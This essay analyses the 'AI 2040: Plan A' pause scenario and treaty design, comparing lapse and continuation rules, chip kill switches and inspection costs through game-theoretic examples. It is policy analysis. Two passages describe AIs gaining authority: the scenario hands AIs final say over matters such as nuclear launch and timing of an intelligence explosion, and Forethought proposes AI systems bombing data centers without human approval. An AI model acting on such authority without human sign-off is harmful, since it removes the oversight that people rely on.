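### Who would end Plan A's pause?

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its policy recommendation as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown."

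The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes its stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, the two countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use that AI to study how to make stronger AI safe. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for benefits, but they are only "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers."

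The pause ends in two steps. When people are very certain that the AIs have the intended goals, they give the AIs final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Then the AIs start an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself. Both steps happen around 2040 in the story, but Alexander thinks the AIs should take until 2100 if they need that long to be sure. Governments would therefore have to decide whether to trust the AIs, and the AIs would largely decide when to resume. Alexander's account includes no vote or responsible body for the decision to trust the AIs, even though it is the last point at which a government could clearly refuse.

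The plan cannot wait indefinitely for that decision. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, which would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. Alexander argues that the countries should finish the work within a decade or two, both for these reasons and because arms agreements tend to collapse.

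### Yelling as a decision procedure

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan it critiques explains in detail how the United States and China would monitor and punish each other, but not how they would settle disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. Under the plan, practices generally become illegal when most nations consider them unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout." The critic objects that states sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by raw power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, likewise asks who would set the capability limits.

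One of the plan's creators responded to the critique by saying that the group had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. He argued that openness about research and the threat of mutual punishment would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise in individual disputes. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage countries from signing, because each would be putting its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival.

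The reply is reasonable for a first draft, but the episode leaves out the reversion point. If Xi had refused, the company might have been free to continue until both presidents agreed to stop it, which would have favored China, or it might have had to wait until both agreed to let it continue, which would have favored the United States. The presidents can bargain in either case, but the default would affect who has to make concessions.

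### Chips that need the rival's permission

Plan A has a clear default for its computer chips, which is that they stop running. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains the arrangement, known in the plan as mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and their chips would run only while China sent encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its data centers in Canada, and their chips would need messages from the United States. If one country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

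The messages amount to a lapse rule for hardware, with far more frequent renewals than any treaty has. Each country's computing requires the other's consent, so either country can veto the other's computing by not sending the messages.

The messages are meant to change the reversion point from a race that becomes more dangerous each year to a shutdown of both countries' data centers. Under Plan A, the countries hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep building computing power, which grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster and take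 less than a day.

The shutdown would be partial. According to Forethought, each country would also keep chips in cold storage, outside the other's control, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States would own 80 percent of these chips and China 8 percent.

### Would the shutdown happen?

The threat of a shutdown has to be very reliable if winning the race is worth a lot. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 10 to a country, winning a secret race is worth 100, and being shut down is worth 0. The country does better by cheating unless the chance of a shutdown is above 90 percent. For a shutdown to happen, the rival has to detect the cheating in time, be able to stop the chips, and choose to do so. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of a shutdown is only about 86 percent, so the country cheats.

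Forethought doubts all three steps. Detection might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over, and a cheater could have secretly disabled the mechanism that stops its chips. The greatest worry is that the rival might not choose a shutdown. If China cut off American data centers, the United States would cut off China's in return, so China might prefer to keep its computing power and race, even from behind. The plan also exposes chip factories and robots to destruction, so carrying out the threat could destroy most of both economies.

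The messages could make this choice easier, depending on how they are sent. If an official has to approve each one, the official can cause a shutdown by doing nothing. If a computer sends them automatically, someone has to order it to stop, so the arrangement works more like a continuation rule.

Forethought suggests going further and letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it conflicts with the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, which Bessent described as ruling out any major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne.

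A country could also use its veto in an unrelated dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China depends less on AI chips than the United States and shuts down both countries' chips to gain an advantage, and another in which an unstable American president does so for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence has a clear signal because radar can detect a missile launch. With AI, experts might disagree about whether a project had become dangerous, which would make an honest shutdown hard to tell from a hostile one.

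The arrangement becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, according to Forethought. The United States could then no longer stop a European project alone and would have to trust China to help.

| Proposal | If nobody acts | Whose consent changes that | Notice | After a lapse or withdrawal |
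|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | The ban continues indefinitely | All parties to end the treaty; any party can leave alone | 12 months | The leaver gives up its chips and still faces force if it pursues superintelligence |
| Agreement by Finke | The cap probably ends after five years, but the wording is unclear | The parties, or a smaller named group, to adopt conditions for raising the cap; the parties to extend it by two years | Four months, after extraordinary events | States can train AI without the cap |
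| Plan A's "continue" messages | The chips stop | The rival, which must keep sending messages | None | Both countries can lose all their computing power except the chips in cold storage |

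## Which default would favor an AI leader, a laggard or the terms in force?

Which default a country should want depends on more than its rank in AI. If a treaty preserves the leader's advantage, the leader should want a continuation rule, while the laggard should want a lapse rule so it can ask for something in return for renewing. If the laggard catches up while the limits are in force, their preferences reverse. If both countries fear a race equally, neither gains much by threatening to refuse renewal.

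Which situation applies depends on what each country gains from the limits, what it would get if they ended on the renewal date, and whether it expects to be stronger or weaker by then. The last of these depends partly on how quickly China is catching up with the United States.

### How large is the American lead?

Every frontier AI model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

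Estimates of the gap in 2026 depend heavily on the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for AI testing, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's tests included unpublished problems, which are harder for developers to prepare a model for. *How far behind are open models?* similarly finds that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

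The gap appears to have narrowed during the year. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as an American model from the previous December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 at the same stage. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had improved on Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate.

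Caixin Global (2026) reports near parity, based on a gap of 2.7 percent in Stanford University's AI Index. That gap is in performance rather than time, and a small difference in scores can take months to close.

The gap also depends on which capability a treaty limits. Import AI (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind in cyber tests, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 fell well short of the newest cyber-capable models in July.

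Most of these figures fit an American lead of two to eight months that shrank somewhat in 2026. They cover only released models, so the true lead could be larger.

### What would a pause be worth to each country?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a three-year pause in which a leader and a laggard both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, without evidence of how much real governments value survival or control. The results show how the parts of the problem are related, but they cannot predict how long a real treaty would last.

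In the example, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4. Each expects half of that control, so it stands to lose 1 + 2 = 3 in a catastrophe. If both pause, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and waiting lowers each country's payoff by 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance is 40 percent and development lowers the payoff by 0.8, so each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If one advances and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6.

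Both countries therefore prefer a pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating. Inspections can remove that temptation, because if inspectors find a secret program in time, the other country resumes development and both get the race payoff of 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough, since a cheater would then get 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 on average, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

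### Why do inspections become more expensive?

Inspectors have to find a secret program before it catches up with the leader. The laggard in the example is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

But computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret program that starts 12 months into the pause would catch up in 8.61 months, and one that starts 24 months in would need only 5.74. The visible gap between the countries has not changed, but inspectors have less than half as long to find the program.

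To keep a 32 percent chance of finding it in time, the countries have to pay for more monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs each country about 10.34 divided by the number of months available. This cost rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after 24 months, which makes the pause less valuable.

| Time since the pause began | Months to find a secret program | Value of the pause to each country, after inspection costs | Gain over a race | Lapse rule, if renewal is due | Continuation rule |
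|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.00 | 1.638 | 0.638 | Both renew | Continues |
| 12 months | 8.61 | 1.299 | 0.299 | Both renew | Continues |
| 18 months | 7.10 | 1.044 | 0.044 | Both renew, with little to gain | Continues |
| 24 months | 5.74 | 0.699 | −0.301 | Both refuse | Continues unless a country leaves |

Gan does not compare defaults, so the last two columns are an extension of the model.

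### When both countries fear a race equally

The two countries in the table have the same payoffs, so a lapse would hurt them equally. If they are equally skilled at bargaining, they renew the pause and neither pays the other.

A country that could credibly make a final offer might do better by demanding nearly everything the other gains from renewal. But that gain is at most 0.638 at the start, 0.299 after a year and 0.044 after 18 months. The veto over renewal loses value as the pause does, so a government that hopes to use the veto to win concessions should want an early first renewal date. Under a continuation rule, neither country can demand anything during the first 18 months, because it would only hurt itself by leaving.

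A lapse rule is still risky for two such countries, because at each renewal date the suspicion that the other will race could end the treaty. In Gan's model, racing remains a stable outcome even when both would prefer a pause, because a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. A continuation rule has no renewal dates, so it is probably safer when both countries want the limits but doubt each other's intentions.

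The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan tries a version in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and the pause only 2.3 percent. At first, the leader would rather lose its position than join a race, so its threat to race if the other country cheats is not credible. A threat to let the treaty lapse would be just as hard to believe if the other country were willing to race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the countries can sustain the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

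### When the terms in force stop working

After month 18.9 in the main example, inspections cost more than the pause is worth. Under a lapse rule, both countries refuse the next renewal and are then free to race openly. Under a continuation rule, the treaty stays in force, even though neither country would choose to pay for the inspections the treaty now needs.

Suppose the countries respond by keeping inspections at the level they paid for in month 18. If the laggard ran a secret program, the chance of finding it in time would fall to about 27 percent by month 24. The laggard would get about 2.61 on average by cheating and 2.5 by complying, before inspection costs. If the leader expects the laggard to cheat, it would get about 0.71 by waiting and 1.0 by racing. Both countries would then have reason to break a treaty that is still legally in force. The UN sanctions on North Korea likewise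 outlasted the panel that monitored them.

The countries could avoid this by improving the terms before month 18.9. Gan considers a requirement that the laggard match the leader's safety research, which in the example lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The pause would then be worth about 1.09 to each country at month 24 instead of 0.70, and it would stay worthwhile until month 25.5. If inspections cost half as much, it would last until month 31.8. Either change would benefit both countries, so they should agree to it under either default. A lapse date forces them to discuss it, while a continuation rule needs a scheduled review to do that.

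### Why the same leader could want either default

So far, the two countries have expected equal shares of control. Now suppose the leader would get 60 percent in a race. Which default it prefers depends on how the treaty affects that advantage.

If the treaty preserves the 60–40 split, the leader has more to protect than the laggard. At the start of the pause, after inspection costs, the leader gains 0.34 and the laggard gains 0.10. If the treaty lets the laggard catch up, and each ends up with half the control, the leader gains 0.27 and the laggard gains 0.75.

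| | The treaty preserves the lead | The laggard draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain from the treaty | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Laggard's gain from the treaty | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Lapse rule, equal bargaining skill | Leader pays 0.12 | Laggard pays 0.24 |
| Continuation rule, free exit | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |
| Country that prefers a lapse rule | Laggard | Leader |

The payments equal half the difference between the two gains, as in the earlier treaty example. The first column uses Gan's payoffs for a 60 percent share, and the second changes them so that the countries share control equally if the pause holds.

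In the first column, the stronger country pays the weaker one because it would lose more from a lapse. A laggard with so little to gain is also more tempted to cheat. Gan finds that the pause in this case stays worthwhile only until month 2.9, compared with month 10.8 if the leader's share is 55 percent and month 18.9 if the shares are equal.

A treaty that forbids all new development is likely to preserve the leader's advantage. The ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty similarly preserved the American lead over Japan.

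A common ceiling, by contrast, lets the laggard keep working until it catches up with the leader. The ceiling in Plan A would work this way because it rises at the same rate for both countries. A cap on training compute is somewhere in between. Finke notes that AI would keep improving under such a cap through better data and algorithms. The leader would lose the advantage of larger training runs but could stay ahead in methods.

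A leader that expects to lose ground under the limits therefore has a reason to want a lapse rule. It could reconsider on a known date without giving notice or taking the blame for leaving. But the date has to come before the laggard catches up. With a lead of two to eight months, a five-year term like the one Finke proposes would probably be too long. By the renewal date the two countries might expect equal shares in a race, in which case the leader's extra leverage would be gone. If China were ahead by then, the veto over renewal could favor China.

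A laggard in this position wants the treaty to continue while it is catching up. Once it expects to win a race, it may prefer a lapse rule too. A government choosing a clause therefore needs to forecast the gap on the renewal date, which is much harder than measuring the gap today.

### What if the rivals become more alike?

Closer rivals have less leverage over each other, but they may find it harder to keep a treaty. Suppose the laggard is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. According to Gan, at the start of a pause it could then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at the cost in the main example, but at half that cost, the two could start a pause.

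Gan also calculates how large a lead a pause needs if the laggard learns nothing from the leader. The minimum is 11.6 months if the two have equal computing power, 7.3 months if the laggard has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter.

These figures can't be compared directly with the measured American lead. The model measures the lead in months of progress after AI has automated the work of machine learning engineers, when research would be much faster than it was in the years behind most of today's estimates. If the two measures were comparable, an eight-month lead would be enough against a rival with half the computing power, while a three-month lead would be too small even against one with a quarter. The result also depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from American ideas, which nobody has directly measured. With the same six-month lag, the pause lasts until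 month 18.9 if the laggard gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, but only until month 2.5 if it gets 41 percent.

If the gap in computing power or capability keeps shrinking, a lapse rule should come with shorter terms. A continuation rule would need more frequent reviews of the inspections, because they could become ineffective sooner while the treaty remained in force.

### How a notice period can weaken a treaty

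A notice period makes cheating more attractive if it also delays a country's response to a breach. In the main example, the leader resumes development as soon as inspectors find a secret program. With a one-month delay, the pause stays worthwhile only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay, until month 10.9. By the same arithmetic, a four-month delay, the notice period in Finke's agreement, would end the pause at about month 4. A 12-month delay, the notice period in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, would prevent the pause from starting.

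Neither proposal necessarily has this problem, since a state may be able to respond to a breach without withdrawing. International law generally lets states suspend a treaty when another party seriously violates it, though an accused government can deny the violation. A continuation rule for AI should therefore end the duty to wait as soon as a violation is confirmed.

A lapse date can make cheating less attractive without more inspections. If the pause ends after 12 months, a program that starts secretly on the first day cannot overtake the leader before the leader is free to resume. Automatic renewal removes that protection because the secret program can continue into the next term. The countries would then have to check each other's facilities before every renewal.

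### Countries whose consent might also be necessary

Gan's model has two countries, while Finke's example has 33, and each of those might be able to block a renewal. If the United States and China want to renew, a small country can ask them for trade or security concessions first, even if it badly wants the treaty because a catastrophe would affect it too. In the main example, the United States and China together gain 1.276 from the pause at the start but only 0.088 after 18 months. If a third country then asked for concessions worth 0.1, they would let the treaty lapse.

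If the limits continue until everyone agrees to relax them, each country can veto relaxation rather than renewal. A government with no AI companies gives up little under the limits and may pay nothing for inspections, so it could keep refusing long after both leading countries wanted the limits relaxed. The terms in force are therefore most likely to last when many countries must consent to end them, and least likely to last when many must consent to renew them.

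Naming a smaller group to decide, as Finke suggests, would reduce both risks. If that group were only the United States and China, their bargaining would again resemble the two-country examples. The other members would have to accept that their safety depended on a decision they could not block.

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a country outside the treaty can start about three months behind the best public American model by Raschka's measure. It would still need chips and skilled researchers to train something better. If it obtained them, the limits would become less valuable to both the leader and the laggard, and each might want to end them. A continuation rule with short notice lets members respond whenever an outsider appears, while a lapse date helps only if it happens to come at the right time.

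### Legislatures can hold a veto too

A government's own legislature can also block renewal. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. If each renewal needed a new Senate vote, a minority of that size could block it every time. Negotiators can avoid this by including an extension option in the original treaty. New START had such an option, so the United States could extend it in 2021 without another Senate vote.

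A continuation rule gives the president more control. Senators cannot end a treaty by withholding their consent, and they may be unable to save one that the president wants to leave. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote. George W. Bush did so in 2002, when he left a treaty with Russia that limited missile defenses.

These rules could affect the leader more than the laggard. China's legislature also ratifies important treaties, but it is much less likely than the U.S. Senate to defy its government. An American negotiator could cite the Senate's doubts to ask for better terms. But those doubts could end a treaty that the president wanted to renew, so a lapse rule that requires a new Senate vote for renewal would be a risky source of leverage for the United States.

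Congress also controls the money for inspections and usually approves it one year at a time. Even if a treaty had no end date, its American monitoring budget could therefore lapse each year unless Congress renewed it. In Gan's example, the inspections have to expand over time, so a constant budget would eventually be too small to deter cheating. A multiyear fund would protect the terms in force better than a continuation rule alone.

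### Does the default matter if a country can leave anyway?

A powerful country will usually leave a treaty that makes it worse off, whatever the default is, if there is no penalty for leaving. In the main example at month 24, each country gets 0.699 by staying and paying for inspections, and 1.0 in a race, so without a penalty the treaty ends under either rule.

But if a country loses more than 0.301 by leaving, for example in trade or trust, the treaty survives under a continuation rule and expires under a lapse rule. The default also matters before month 18.9, because a lapse rule can then lead to payments between the countries and free exit cannot.

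How much a country would lose by leaving an AI agreement is very uncertain. Finke assumes that little besides reputation would hold the great powers to an agreement. Reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI still benefit from trading with countries that lack it, and Finke is unsure that they would. A leader that expected AI to make it nearly self-sufficient might therefore care little about its reputation. A laggard that still needed foreign markets and technology would lose more by leaving, so a continuation rule could bind the laggard more tightly than the leader.

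Treaty drafters can change this balance. Scher and colleagues propose that a departing country must give up its advanced chips, which would hurt the leader more if it had more chips to lose. But harsher exit terms make secret cheating more attractive than open withdrawal. A country that announces its departure alerts its rival and gets at most the race payoff of 1.0, while one whose secret program succeeds gets 3.2. Harsher terms therefore protect the limits only if inspectors are likely to catch a country that stays and cheats.
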